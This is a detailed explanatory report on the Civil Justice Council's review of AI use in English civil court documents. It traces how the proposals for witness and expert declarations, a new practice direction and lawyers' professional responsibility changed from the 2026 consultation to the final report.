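# How the Civil Justice Council's AI court documents proposals changed from consultation to final report

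## The Civil Justice Council's review and the documents it covers

The Civil Justice Council (CJC) is the statutory body that advises on the civil justice system of England and Wales. In January 2025 it agreed to set up a working group on whether court rules should govern the use of AI in preparing court documents. The group published its final report, with 15 recommendations, on 29 October 2026. Lawyers would still not have to declare that they had used AI to draft pleadings or written arguments. Witnesses of fact, who give evidence of what they saw, did or know, would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements. Experts would have to declare if AI had generated or influenced the substance of their reports. A new practice direction, which supplements the court rules and tells parties how to comply with them, would bring these rules together.

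### Who advises and who makes the rules

The CJC's proposals are not yet binding, because it makes recommendations that other bodies decide whether to adopt. According to the Civil Justice Council's web page for the review, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, its statutory functions include keeping the civil justice system under review and considering how to make it more accessible, fair and efficient. In its annual report for 2024-25, the Civil Justice Council (2026) says it makes recommendations to the government, the judiciary and the two committees that make procedural rules for the civil courts and for online proceedings. Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs the council as Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice. Its members include judges, a barrister, a solicitor and people appointed for fields such as insurance, housing and small business.

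An earlier project on legal costs shows how the CJC's advice can take effect. Vos asked the CJC for the review in 2022, and the final report came out in May 2023, according to the council's news page. Vos accepted its recommendations that December. In January 2024, the guideline hourly rates, which judges use when they assess what a losing party should pay for the winner's solicitors, rose by 6.66%.

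The Civil Procedure Rule Committee has made the civil procedure rules since section 2 of the Civil Procedure Act 1997 established it, as Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court justice, explained in a speech. The Civil Procedure Rules are a code in numbered Parts that governs a claim from its start to judgment and beyond. Practice directions supplement the Parts. Part 32, for example, deals with evidence, and its practice direction, PD 32, requires a witness statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. When the CJC's group asked whether AI needed "rules", it meant both the Parts and the practice directions.

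A statement of truth is a signed sentence confirming that the signer, or the party on whose behalf it is given, believes the facts in a document are true. The usual form for a witness is "I believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true". Anyone who makes a false statement in such a document without honestly believing it risks proceedings for contempt of court. Experts sign a longer version, set out in PD 35.

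### The kinds of document

The Civil Justice Council's interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), sets out the scope of the group's review. It defines a court document as one that somebody creates to provide to the court, and sorts these documents into four categories.

- A **statement of case**, also called a pleading, sets out what a party claims or denies. Particulars of claim, defences and grounds of appeal all belong here, and each needs a statement of truth.
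- A **skeleton argument** is an advocate's written outline of the argument for a hearing. The group put chronologies, lists of issues and case summaries in the same category. None of these carries a statement of truth.
- A **witness statement** contains a person's evidence of fact, in principle in that person's own words, although a solicitor usually prepares the text.
- An **expert report** gives the opinion of a specialist, such as a surgeon or an accountant, who has separate duties under the Civil Procedure Rules.

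Disclosure lists are not among the four. In a disclosure list, a party tells its opponent which relevant documents it has or once had. The group consulted on these lists too because parties already use AI to search large collections of documents, but it saw no pressing need for a new requirement.

The categories differ most in whose words they contain. A skeleton argument is the work of a regulated professional, who answers for it to the court and to a regulator. A witness statement or an expert report is evidence, and is supposed to come from the witness or expert rather than the lawyer. The group based its proposals on that difference. In February 2026 it suggested declarations essentially where AI had generated evidence on which a court would be asked to rely, and suggested none for lawyers' own drafting. The division is not perfectly clean, because lawyers sometimes give witness statements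 themselves at an early stage of a case, and a client may sign the statement of truth on a pleading that a barrister wrote.

### What the group could and could not consider

The CJC's executive committee approved the original terms of reference, which covered whether rules were needed for legal representatives' use of AI in preparing court documents. The terms named pleadings, witness statements and expert reports as examples. A legal representative here is a solicitor, barrister or other authorised lawyer acting for a party. Read literally, the terms covered a solicitor who used AI on an expert's report but not an expert who did the same. The group asked for an amendment, and the revised terms also covered experts' own use. Without the amendment, one of the two new declarations in the final report would have been outside the remit.

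The group did not examine judges' use of AI or the deliberate use of AI to put false evidence before a court. It also left out litigants in person (parties who conduct a case without a lawyer), whom no professional regulator oversees, though it suggested that the CJC might want a separate report on them. Its remit was confined to civil justice, so it did not cover criminal and family courts. The remit also excluded the question of whether the stricter regime for trial witness statements in the Business and Property Courts, which hear commercial and property disputes, should extend to every civil court.

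The group also excluded administrative uses, its term for transcription, accessibility software, formatting, spelling and grammar correction, and anything else that does not generate substantive content. It was concerned with systems that do tasks said to require intelligence, above all generative AI. Legal research software did not fit clearly into either category. Its results can end up in a skeleton argument, and the members disagreed about whether it should concern them.

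The best-known danger of AI in litigation is that language models sometimes invent case citations that look real, an error known as hallucination. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, decided in June 2025, Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior High Court judge, set out the duties of lawyers who put such material before a court and the court's powers to respond, which range from public admonition to referral to the police. The group considered that a lawyer who relies on fictitious authorities already breaches professional duties, so there was little need for a new rule on this. It still had to consider the smaller question of whether courts and opponents also need to be told about AI use when nobody has breached those duties.

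Courts abroad had answered the question in different ways. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a brief prepared with generative AI to disclose this on its first page. A magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania requires anyone filing a paper to identify the AI-generated portions and the tool, and to certify that every citation is accurate. In New South Wales, an affidavit or witness statement must state that AI was not used to generate its content. Singapore requires no statement up front, though its courts may ask for one. The group took what it called a "very brief look" at these rules, found no consensus, and decided that a full comparison would be a poor use of its limited resources. It later proposed a declaration for trial statements that closely resembles the New South Wales requirement for witness statements, but did not cite that requirement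 in the proposal.

### The working group

Sir Colin Birss chaired the group, and Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, was his deputy. Four members came from the CJC itself: John Cuss, a solicitor; John Sorabji, a barrister; Professor Sue Prince, a lay representative; and Dan Hoadley, the member for digital technology. Shobana Iyer represented the Bar Council, the professional body for barristers, and Lisa McClory represented the Law Society, the equivalent body for solicitors. The CJC's web page lists all eight, but the annex to the interim report omits Hoadley without explanation. No member represented expert witnesses, although the group had asked to include their use of AI in the review.

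The sources give Birss several titles because his post changed. He was Deputy Head of Civil Justice when the group began and Chancellor of the High Court by the interim report. *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (Legal Futures, 2026) described him as the incoming Master of the Rolls. The Deputy Head of Civil Justice chairs the Civil Procedure Rule Committee from day to day (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, *Annual Report 2024-2025*), and the Master of the Rolls is its chair by statute (Civil Procedure Rule Committee, *CPRC Minutes May 2025*, 2025). The judge who led the review is therefore due to head the committee that has to act on it. The committee could still disagree with its chair, but his position makes it less likely that the recommendations will be ignored.

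### From the first meeting to the consultation

Birss hinted at the group's existence during a panel at London International Disputes Week in 2025, and the legal press reported it within days, including So (2025) in a June article, *UK's Civil Justice Council establishes artificial intelligence-focused working group*. The interim report, which was also the consultation paper, followed on 17 February 2026. Respondents had eight weeks, until midnight on 14 April, to reply, and could choose which questions to answer. They had to attach the Civil Justice Council's *CJC consultation cover sheet* (2026), which let them mark a response as public, anonymous or confidential.

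Carolino (2026) reported in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* that Birss, in his foreword to the final report, thanked contributors for "the many responses" and added that the group had considered all of them carefully. Neither that article nor the accounts in Legal Futures and the trade publication Local Government Lawyer give the number of responses or a breakdown by type of consultee.

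A few consultees are known because they published their responses or mentioned them. The Bar Council responded on behalf of the Bar, which it says has nearly 18,000 members. The Birmingham Law Society, a local body of solicitors, submitted a 13-page document, *Response to consultation on The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026). Weightmans, a law firm that writes about the review for insurers, says that it responded. The day after the consultation opened, the Expert Witness Institute published a notice by Mosby (2026), *Civil Justice Council Consultation on Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, saying that the Institute would respond.

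These four respondents cannot be treated as representative, because confidential responses are missing and organisations with a press office are the most likely to publish theirs. Still, three of the four are lawyers or bodies of lawyers, who have an obvious interest in the conclusion that their existing duties are enough. If the other responses came from similar respondents, agreement on that point would be weaker evidence than agreement between lawyers, judges and court users.

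In his thanks, Birss does not link any response to a particular recommendation either. There is a direct link for litigants in person, where Legal Futures reports that the group made its recommendation because the responses called for guidance. Elsewhere, a recommendation may only match something a consultee published. This is weaker evidence of influence, because the group may already have held the view, as it did on lawyers' drafting, or heard it from dozens of others.

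### The June update

A short statement on the outcome of the consultation gave the first public account of the responses, before the final report. Reed Smith dates the statement to 30 June 2026, and the legal press covered it in July and August.

The update's position on lawyers' drafting was close to final. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) quotes the CJC as reporting "a high degree of alignment across respondents". The CJC considered professional responsibility sufficient to govern pleadings, skeleton arguments and similar documents. Dechert used stronger wording and wrote of a strong consensus, as did Weightmans in *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents* (2026). Neither firm gave a figure, and it is impossible to tell how large the dissenting minority was or what it wanted.

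On expert evidence, the group's "direction of travel" was towards "proportionate transparency", though it had not yet turned this into a draft declaration. It also recognised that litigants in person raised distinct and changing problems. Respondents disagreed about extra safeguards for witness statements, and the group had not decided whether existing ones were enough. All these positions were subject to finalisation, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council consultation highlights concerns over use of AI*. The group planned to do more work on witness statements and then submit a draft report to the CJC.

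### The final report and the rules in December 2026

By the time the final report appeared on 29 October, the group had decided its position on witnesses and settled on a declaration. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* quotes Vos welcoming the result as a "proportionate, risk-based approach".

Under the recommendations, the Civil Procedure Rule Committee would draft the practice direction and provide for the new declarations. The legal regulators, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority and the Bar Standards Board, would explore joint guidance and training on responsible use. The CJC would urgently consider, with the committee, what to do about litigants in person. Until the committee acts, the Civil Procedure Rules do not require witnesses or experts in England and Wales to make either of the proposed declarations.

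As of early December 2026, there is no sign that any rule has changed. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported on 9 November that a judge had given experts an instruction in line with the CJC's recommendation, but a judge's instruction does not amend the Civil Procedure Rules. Irish Legal News' *NI* covers a practice direction on AI in civil proceedings that Dame Siobhan Keegan, the Lady Chief Justice of Northern Ireland, issued in November. This is not the one the CJC asked for, and it has no force in England and Wales because Northern Ireland is a separate jurisdiction with its own courts and rules.

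## A new practice direction and a test based on what AI did

The CJC has asked for a practice direction based mainly on what AI did to a court document, and much less on whether someone used AI. The working group developed this test during the review. It had drawn a similar but rougher distinction in February 2026, and the published responses show where consultees expected problems with the earlier version.

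### The lines the group drew in February

The interim report from the Civil Justice Council's group based its proposals on a type of technology, mainly generative AI, which produces text, images or video from a user's prompts. It then exempted administrative uses, such as transcribing speech or correcting grammar.

The type of AI tool does not determine how it is used. For example, a lawyer might use a generative AI chatbot only to correct punctuation. Under the exemption, that use needs no declaration, even though the chatbot is the sort of tool the group was worried about.

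The paper's general definition treated AI help with grammar as harmless, but elsewhere the paper doubted whether such help was allowed in trial statements. The group imagined a solicitor using AI to tidy up the grammar of a trial statement in the Business and Property Courts, or to put the witness's point better. It thought this "would appear to go beyond what is permitted" by the practice direction for those courts. The group partly acknowledged the problem when it noted that its distinctions "are not the same in different contexts".

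The group exempted transcription, although it observed that no general rule requires lawyers to check the output of automatic transcription tools. A tool that transcribes "can't" as "can" changes a witness's evidence as much as one that rewrites it.

The third difficulty was legal research software, on which the members disagreed. In its discussion of statements of case, the group described this software as identifying legislation and cases, generating legal argument, or both. These are rather different tasks, because a lawyer given only a list of cases still has to read them and build the argument, but may be tempted to paste in an argument the software has already written.

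The Bar Council relied on much the same difference, between tools that can generate content, including invented authorities, and tools that only retrieve it. It saw no principled basis for making lawyers disclose AI-assisted research when they need not disclose their use of Westlaw or Practical Law, established research services that increasingly include AI themselves. The Bar Council did not vouch for any product. It reported no consensus on how reliable individual tools are, and its own guidance cites a study that cast doubt on AI research tools.

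The disagreement lost most of its practical importance for lawyers' own documents in October. If a lawyer need not declare AI use in a skeleton argument, nobody has to decide whether research software counts. The disagreement still matters for evidence. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers saying that even routine preparation and research could fall within the guidance.

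### Whether "artificial intelligence" is clear enough

Part 9 of the interim report raised four general questions that applied across the different kinds of document. One was whether the term "artificial intelligence" is clear enough to use in rules. The group accepted that the term's technical scope is open to significant debate, but thought it might be clear enough in this context.

Three consultees published answers to all four questions: the Bar Council, the Birmingham Law Society and the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (2026), or APIL, a body of lawyers who act for injured people. All three were willing to accept the term, though for different reasons.

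The Bar Council turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's definition of AI, which it said 47 governments have adopted. The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate output such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is broad enough that it could include a spelling checker that predicts which word the writer meant, or a search engine that ranks its results. A rule that relied on this definition alone would cover almost every document a modern law office produces, and the exemption for administrative uses would be nearly the only limit on it.

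The Bar Council concluded that the term "AI" was clear enough for the CJC's questions, which mainly concerned generative AI. But it opposed special rules for skeleton arguments partly because AI lacked a clear and workable definition. The two answers are consistent only if the term can support a narrow rule about evidence but not a broad one about lawyers' drafting, which is roughly the position the group reached. The Bar Council also thought a tool's reliability mattered more than the definition, and that the technology was too new for anyone to draw a clear line between reliable and unreliable tools.

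APIL wanted any rules to adopt the definition of AI used by the Law Society or the legal regulators. Solicitors would then at least not have to use one definition for their regulator and another for the court.

Birmingham Law Society's *Response to consultation on CJC The Use of AI* (2026), written by its Legal Tech Committee, came closest to the eventual test. The committee thought the term was probably workable if it came with practical explanation, but that it was harder to distinguish one form of use from another. It wanted the rules to focus less on whether a tool "is marketed as AI" and more on whether its use "generates, alters or materially influences substantive content" before the court.

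### Where administrative use ends

The group also asked whether consultees agreed with its distinctions between administrative uses and the generation of substantive content, and between evidence of fact and the product of legal research. The Bar Council supported both. It pointed out that tools for administrative tasks have existed for a long time, and that the ability to generate substance is new. It added that AI can also do work in litigation that is neither administrative nor the generation of evidence. Drafting a legal argument is one example.

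APIL was more concerned about the consequences of a mistake. It asked for guidance on where administrative use stops and generative use begins, because the answer could affect the outcome of a claim. It did not want claimants to suffer because somebody else had failed to check or declare AI output. This worry is fair in personal injury work, where a claim often depends on a medical report that the claimant did not write and cannot assess.

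The Birmingham Law Society agreed with the basic distinction but doubted that the boundary would remain stable. It said some tools with administrative functions also suggest wording, alter expression or generate summaries that affect substance. A user can move from one kind of use to the other without switching programs or noticing the change. The Society therefore encouraged the CJC to "frame the distinction functionally". The central question would be whether the use changes a document's meaning, evidence, legal analysis or presentation enough to matter to the court.

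### The functional, risk-based approach

In October the group recommended that the new practice direction "adopt a functional, risk-based approach to AI use", Legal Futures reported. Local Government Lawyer says the rules would focus on whether AI has generated or influenced a document's substantive content, and on the risk this poses to the integrity of proceedings and the administration of justice.

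Suppose a solicitor records an interview with a witness to a road accident, and an AI assistant transcribes it accurately and numbers the paragraphs. The evidence is unchanged. But if the solicitor then asks the assistant to make the account clearer, and it changes "I think the light was red" to "The light was red", it has removed a doubt that the case may depend on. A rule based only on whether the solicitor had used AI would treat the transcript and the rewritten account alike.

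The risk also depends on the document. Much less is at stake if the assistant sharpens a sentence in a skeleton argument, because an advocate is supposed to put the client's case persuasively and answers personally for any overstatement, and the judge knows that the document is argument. If the test considered only what the AI did, lawyers would have to declare a great deal, since generating the text of a defence is about as substantive as a use of AI can be. Because the group also assesses risk, it can leave lawyers' drafting to professional duties and ask for declarations from witnesses and experts.

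Consultees may have supplied some of the language for this approach, but the published sources do not establish that they did. The group had already used the phrase "substantive content" in February. "Functional" and "influenced" came later, after the Birmingham Law Society had used close equivalents of both in April. The CJC's statement on the outcome of the consultation, as quoted by Legal Futures, also mentioned concerns that AI tools could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", but the quoted passage does not identify who had raised them. The press coverage of the final report does not credit the Society or any other respondent with the test. The match with the Society's response is also inexact, because the Society would have covered only AI that "materially" influences content, and the declaration for witnesses, as reported, has no such qualification.

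A functional test still requires knowing what counts as AI. The proposed declaration is only about AI tools, although a solicitor who personally tidies up a witness's sentence may also influence its substance. Somebody will have to decide whether the declaration covers a word processor that offers to rephrase a line. Local Government Lawyer and Carolino report no definition of AI among the recommendations, so that decision may fall to the Civil Procedure Rule Committee.

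### No general duty to name the tool

In February the Civil Justice Council's group saw arguments for and against having a declaration name the AI tool. Naming it would be more transparent and let others verify that the person had used "a recognised and trusted AI model". But it might also suggest that responsibility for the content had moved from the lawyer to the software, which the group called undesirable. The group added that guidance could deal with transparency without a rule.

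The Bar Council was the most in favour of naming the AI tool. It made a possible exception for skeleton arguments and similar documents, if the lawyer declared that somebody had checked the AI's output. It wanted the tool named wherever else the rules required a declaration, because a declaration is meant to show that AI has not made the document unreliable, and nobody can judge that accurately without knowing the product. The Birmingham Law Society wanted naming to be "targeted rather than universal". It saw little value in naming the tool for statements of case and advocacy documents, but more for expert reports and possibly some translations.

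APIL also thought names would help people assess the tools that experts and translators use, but it objected that a firm may have built its tool in-house, the tool may not be publicly available, or the supplier's contract may restrict what the firm can disclose. In the first two cases, knowing the name would not help the opponent test the tool.

In its final report, the group decided against a general rule that lawyers must name their AI tools, according to Local Government Lawyer. The coverage gives no separate reason for this, but the decision follows from the group's wider position. When the group explained the proposed declaration for witnesses, it stressed that the focus was on the result of using AI, and "not on the use itself or the tool that produces the result", as Legal Futures quotes it. The decision also fits the group's earlier worry about shifting responsibility and its choice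 not to make lawyers declare AI use in pleadings and arguments, since naming a tool would reveal that AI was used.

The outcome matches what the Birmingham Law Society wanted for lawyers' documents. It is only a partial defeat for the Bar Council, which also opposed declarations in those documents. The Bar Council's argument was strongest for evidence, but a witness who declares that AI did not influence the substance of a statement has no tool to name as an influence. An expert who declares that it did, however, must give enough detail for others to test the evidence.

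### No need to ask the court first

The last of the four questions was whether the rules should include a power to permit a party to use AI for a specific purpose. The Civil Justice Council's group recognised that a party could already apply for this permission, so a new rule might be unnecessary, but leaned towards adding one because it "may assist".

The three responses differed. The Birmingham Law Society liked the idea and preferred a general power to a list of approved purposes. It argued that a general power would let judges respond to new technology in unusual or technically complex cases without constant changes to the rules. APIL saw no need, because it thought the existing rules and application procedures were enough. The Bar Council thought that nobody could answer the question reliably in a consultation, and that courts should consider each use of each technology as cases came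 up.

Carolino reports that the group did not recommend requiring parties to apply for permission before using AI to prepare material for civil proceedings. The consultation addressed a slightly different point, the court's power to give permission to a party who wants approval in advance. A requirement would also prevent other parties from using AI in this way until they had permission. Without that requirement, parties can still make the kind of application that the group thought was already open to them.

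Carolino gives no reason for the decision, but the structure of the proposals suggests one. In New South Wales, a party can ask the court, in exceptional cases, for leave to use AI on an annex or exhibit to a witness statement, which lifts a restriction on using AI. The CJC's proposals contain no comparable restriction to lift, since the declaration for witnesses would not prevent the use of any particular tool. A permission requirement would also have led to more applications and higher costs, just to inform judges of uses that the group mostly thought they did not need to hear about. APIL wanted this result, but nothing in the coverage links it to APIL's response.

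### What the practice direction would contain

Most of the proposed text would restate duties that lawyers already have. Legal Futures reports that the group wants it to "consolidate and clarify" how the courts approach the accuracy and verification of AI-assisted work and lawyers' responsibility for it. The text would also give guidance on the existing sanctions for misuse, which *Ayinde* set out in 2025, and on particular contexts such as preparing witness statements. Guidance on disclosure might follow, depending on a separate working group that is considering changes to PD 57AD, the practice direction on disclosure in the Business and Property Courts.

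Much of the material on accuracy and verification already appears in guidance that the judiciary issued to judges in October 2025, which the Civil Justice Council quoted in its interim report. Under that guidance, legal representatives are responsible for what they put before a court and have a professional obligation to ensure that it is accurate and appropriate. They need not normally mention responsible use of AI, although this depends on context. Until the profession is familiar with the technology, judges may sometimes have to remind individual lawyers of their obligations and confirm that they have independently verified research or citations from a chatbot.

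All of this was addressed to judges. Lawyers could find the same duties, but they were spread across the professional codes and judgments. The practice direction would put them in one text addressed to the people who have to comply.

The declarations need their own provisions. In February the group proposed adding the experts' declaration to PD 35, beside the expert's statement of truth. Carolino describes the final recommendation on experts as an amendment to the Civil Procedure Rules. Someone preparing an expert report may therefore have to read the new practice direction together with changes elsewhere in the rules.

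### Why a group that saw little need for rules asked for one

The February paper proposed no further rules or practice directions for statements of case, skeleton arguments and witness statements not meant for trial, as long as the document named the legal representative responsible for it. The group left guidance to the professional bodies. Eight months later, it recommended a practice direction on AI in general that would include guidance.

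The two positions are closer than they sound, because the practice direction would impose few new duties on lawyers. The group still wanted regulation to start with legal representatives and their professional regulators. The practice direction would supplement the joint guidance and training that the group asked the regulators and the Legal Services Board, which oversees them, to explore. But by October the group wanted the court's own code to include some of the guidance it had left to the professions in February.

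The published responses contain an argument for this change. The Bar Council agreed that guidance is for professional bodies, but still thought there had to be "at least some Rules or Practice Directions or Guidance". It pointed to the technology's weaknesses and said that courts cannot necessarily be confident about AI literacy, even among legal practitioners. This is a notable admission from the body that represents barristers. It weakens the case for relying on professional duties alone, because a duty to verify gives limited protection if the lawyer does not understand what can go wrong.

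The other two bodies were less keen on formal rules. The Birmingham Law Society said it would prefer guidance if the CJC found a further step necessary for advocacy documents. The guidance could state that lawyers must independently verify every authority, quotation, reference and proposition before filing a document. APIL considered the current rules and professional standards sufficient for lawyers, and wanted guidance instead of a formal rule even for trial witness statements. A practice direction that mainly explains existing duties gives the Bar Council what it asked for and should be largely acceptable to the other two. Again, the coverage does not credit any of the three bodies.

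Another reason for a practice direction is that it can address litigants in person, whereas guidance from the Bar Standards Board or the Solicitors Regulation Authority applies only to the people they regulate. Carolino reports that the Civil Procedure Rule Committee should revise the new text as needed once the CJC has made recommendations about litigants in person. With a practice direction already in place, the committee could add any resulting provisions to it.

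### Who has to approve it

The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would draft the practice direction but cannot bring it into force alone. Under the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, the power to make practice directions belongs to the Lord Chief Justice or a judge they nominate, and the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for justice, generally has to agree. For the civil courts, the Master of the Rolls normally makes the direction and a justice minister approves it on the Lord Chancellor's behalf. Parliament has no formal part in this. To change the rules themselves, the committee makes a statutory instrument, which the government lays before Parliament.

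Birss became Master of the Rolls on 1 November 2026, three days after his group's report came out, so he would normally make the new direction. The minister's agreement is therefore the main approval still needed from outside the judiciary and the committee. Neither Local Government Lawyer nor Carolino reports a deadline for the draft.

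## Statements of case and skeleton arguments: no declaration by lawyers

The Civil Justice Council's position on lawyers' own documents hardly changed between February and October 2026. In the interim report, the council's group proposed no further rules for a statement of case produced with AI, provided that it "bears the name of the legal representative who is taking professional responsibility" for it. The group proposed the same for skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents. It also consulted on an alternative, a declaration of whether the lawyer had used AI, and asked anyone who preferred this which uses the declaration should cover.

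### The group's reasons

Lawyers are already responsible for what they file. Barristers and solicitors must act with honesty and integrity towards the court, must not mislead it, and must put forward only properly arguable points. These duties apply whether a lawyer writes a paragraph or takes it from a colleague or a chatbot. A skeleton argument carries no statement of truth, but the group did not think this called for a different approach from the one for statements of case. For both, it wanted the court to be able to see who took professional responsibility.

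A declaration would also need to list the uses it covered. The group gave three possible examples: generating text that sets out evidence or asserts facts, administrative uses, and using research software to find sources or generate legal argument. Real work does not always fit these categories. A solicitor might ask an AI tool to put 300 emails in date order and summarise each one, then write the particulars of claim from the summaries. The tool wrote none of the pleading, but an important email it left out may be missing from the pleading too. A declaration limited to generated text would not cover this use, while one that included any use of AI in preparation would cover almost everything.

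The group expected the difficulty to grow as suppliers built AI into ordinary legal software. It thought lawyers were rapidly approaching a point where it might be hard to tell when and how they had used AI. It also feared that anything beyond an acknowledgement of responsibility would raise more questions for the court and add to delays.

A declaration would seem to serve little purpose for Garfield Law, a firm that uses an AI platform to produce simple court documents, including particulars of claim. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates the firm, required it to designate solicitors who remain accountable for professional standards, and a human lawyer oversees every document. If Garfield had to declare its use of AI, every document would carry the same declaration, which would not help a judge tell whether a particular document was sound.

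The group's reasoning is weaker on errors that are hard to see. The group acknowledged that language models reflect the errors and biases in their training data, and that these may be harder to identify than invented cases. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes but has no equivalent check for a slanted summary of the facts. Professional responsibility gives lawyers a reason to look for such problems, but they may not be able to find them.

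### What happened in *Ayinde*

The group relied heavily on *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, the June 2025 judgment on lawyers who cite fictitious cases. The High Court dealt with two claims together. In the first, a housing claim against Haringey, a pupil barrister (a barrister in the final stage of training) cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using generative AI, but the judges concluded that the barrister had either used it or deliberately included fake citations.

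In the second claim, against Qatar National Bank, the claimant's side cited 45 authorities, 18 of which did not exist. The claimant had done the research, partly with AI tools, and the solicitor had relied on it without checking. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators but did not start contempt proceedings.

Dame Victoria Sharp based the judgment on the duties that lawyers already had. In a passage that the Civil Justice Council quoted, she said the court must be able to "rely without question on the integrity of those who appear before it". The judgment listed seven possible responses to false material:

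- a public admonition of the lawyer
- an order for costs
- a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay personally for costs that their conduct has caused
- striking out the case
- referral to a regulator
- proceedings for contempt of court
- referral to the police

A declaration would probably not have prevented either incident. In the Haringey case, the court would have relied on a declaration from the same person who denied using AI. Under the CJC's alternative, the solicitor in the bank case would have had to say whether "the legal representative" had used AI, and could have answered no because the client had used it. In both cases, the lawyers would have found the problem if they had looked up every citation, which they already had a duty to do.

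That last point also counts against the group, since the existing duties had not prevented the false citations either. The judges said that guidance alone was not enough, and called on regulators and the people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures. *Ayinde* is therefore good evidence that the courts have enough powers to punish a lawyer, but much weaker evidence that those powers make lawyers check their work beforehand.

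### Disclosure orders in the United States

Some American courts require parties to disclose their use of AI before any problem arises. In the Northern District of Texas, the first-page disclosure need only show that a party used generative AI, but the presiding judge may then direct the party to identify the specific parts it prepared with AI.

Magistrate Judge José Arteaga's order of May 2025, in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, goes further. It covers complaints, answers, motions, briefs and any other paper filed in a case assigned to him, whether by an attorney or by a person without a lawyer. Filers must identify the AI-generated portions and the tool, and explain how they used it. They must also certify the accuracy of every citation to the law or the case record. Anyone who fails to comply risks a financial penalty or, if they are a lawyer, referral to the state bar.

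The Pennsylvania order gives an opponent something specific to check, but a lawyer who rewrites an AI draft three times has to work out which sentences still count as generated. The certificate about citations avoids this problem because it concerns the finished document. New South Wales uses a similar certificate for written submissions. An author who used AI must verify in the submissions that the citations exist, are accurate and are relevant.

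American opinion is also divided. Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same* describes a proposed rule that would explicitly state attorneys' duty to check for errors from generative AI. The committee that proposed it thought disclosure of AI use unnecessary, although a judge could still ask about it later, particularly after spotting a possible hallucination. The position in England and Wales is similar, as judges' guidance already allows them to ask lawyers whether they have verified AI research.

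### The case for relying on professional duties

The Bar Council agreed with both February proposals. It pointed out that statements of case are generally not in the client's own words, so AI drafting does not replace anyone's evidence. A barrister who signs a statement of case must ensure that it is accurate and arguable and has a proper basis in evidence and law. The Bar Council thought further requirements would duplicate these obligations and add complexity "without materially enhancing the protection afforded to the court".

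The Bar Council also set out what it would accept if the CJC insisted on a declaration. For statements of case, the declaration would cover only AI used to generate text, or to set out evidence or assertions of fact. For skeleton arguments, it thought the New South Wales wording might be appropriate. It admitted that this would only state what a practitioner "is required to do in any event". That supports its claim that a declaration would be redundant, but makes it harder to argue that this version would be a burden.

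APIL, the personal injury lawyers' association, reached the same conclusion but put more emphasis on cost. It argued that a declaration would conflict with the UK's pro-innovation approach and use up some of the time AI saves. It also predicted satellite litigation, meaning disputes about side issues rather than the claim itself. Opponents could argue over where and how a lawyer had used AI, at the clients' expense.

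APIL did support declarations for experts, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists but usually cannot tell whether a surgeon's report is right. This is a better reason for treating lawyers' documents differently from experts' reports than the fact that lawyers have regulators, since many experts have regulators too.

### The case for declarations

The fullest published case against the February proposal came from costs lawyers, who specialise in what one side must pay towards the other's legal bill. The Association of Costs Lawyers (2026), in *ACL: All court documents should include declaration on use of AI*, wanted a declaration on every court document, whoever wrote it. It described this as half of a "dual framework" in which regulators would set standards of competence and conduct, and procedural rules would require transparency.

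The Association reported "numerous cases" in which solicitors signed bills of costs prepared by unregulated costs professionals, and the bills later proved inaccurate. The court and the paying party usually cannot go behind the signature on a bill, so an error may be difficult to challenge. The Association therefore wanted even documents with a statement of truth to disclose AI use. It suggested that signatories might also have to confirm that they had checked any AI output.

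It also wanted a declaration identifying the accountable legal representative for documents without a statement of truth, such as points of dispute (the paying party's objections to a bill) and the replies to them. This proposal is close to the CJC's condition that a named lawyer take responsibility.

The Association would have lawyers declare only AI used to generate or materially alter substantive content, not spell checking or formatting. In October the CJC's group adopted a similar test for evidence but declined to apply it to advocacy documents.

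The Law Society took a position between the two sides, although its representative sat on the working group. Carey's *Law Society supports disclosure obligations for AI use in court documents* quotes its call for "new, straightforward and pragmatic obligations", under which lawyers would disclose AI use, or declare that they had not used it, in prescribed circumstances. The Society preferred to introduce new rules gradually, with guidance and training in place, and did not want immediate changes to the Civil Procedure Rules.

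Thorne (2026) describes the Law Society's position more broadly, as requirements to state clearly when AI has been used in court documents. Carey's account limits the obligations to prescribed circumstances. Neither article lists those circumstances, so it is unclear whether the Society wanted a declaration on an ordinary skeleton argument. The Society did accept that transparency might sometimes require more than professional duties, a principle that the Bar Council and APIL resisted for lawyers' documents.

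The Law Society warned that new disclosure rules would be insufficient without guidance, training and governance (Sareen, 2026, *Law Society Says AI Court Guidance Lags Behind Rising Use*). Its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, told the New Law Journal that training and good governance "must work alongside new rules on transparency".

### Which side has the better argument

The costs lawyers' evidence about inaccurate bills is a real problem for the Bar Council's argument that the signatory's responsibility is enough. If solicitors sign bills without checking them properly, some will presumably sign AI drafts in the same way, especially when the draft is long and reads well.

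But the Association reported errors by people, and did not say that AI had caused them. A declaration of AI use would not have exposed those errors. The Association's other suggestion, that the signatory confirm they have checked the output, addresses the problem more directly, but it relies on the same solicitor who signed the inaccurate bill. A separate sentence about checking might make some solicitors stop and think, while others would just add it to their template.

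The argument also applies better to bills than to skeleton arguments. An opponent who cannot normally go behind the signature on a bill has good reason to want more information before accepting it. A skeleton argument cites its authorities, so the opponent and judge can look them up whatever the lawyer says about AI. In the Haringey case, the council's lawyers discovered the problem by looking for the cited cases. A declaration of AI use would not spare the innocent side this checking, because it would not reveal which citations were false.

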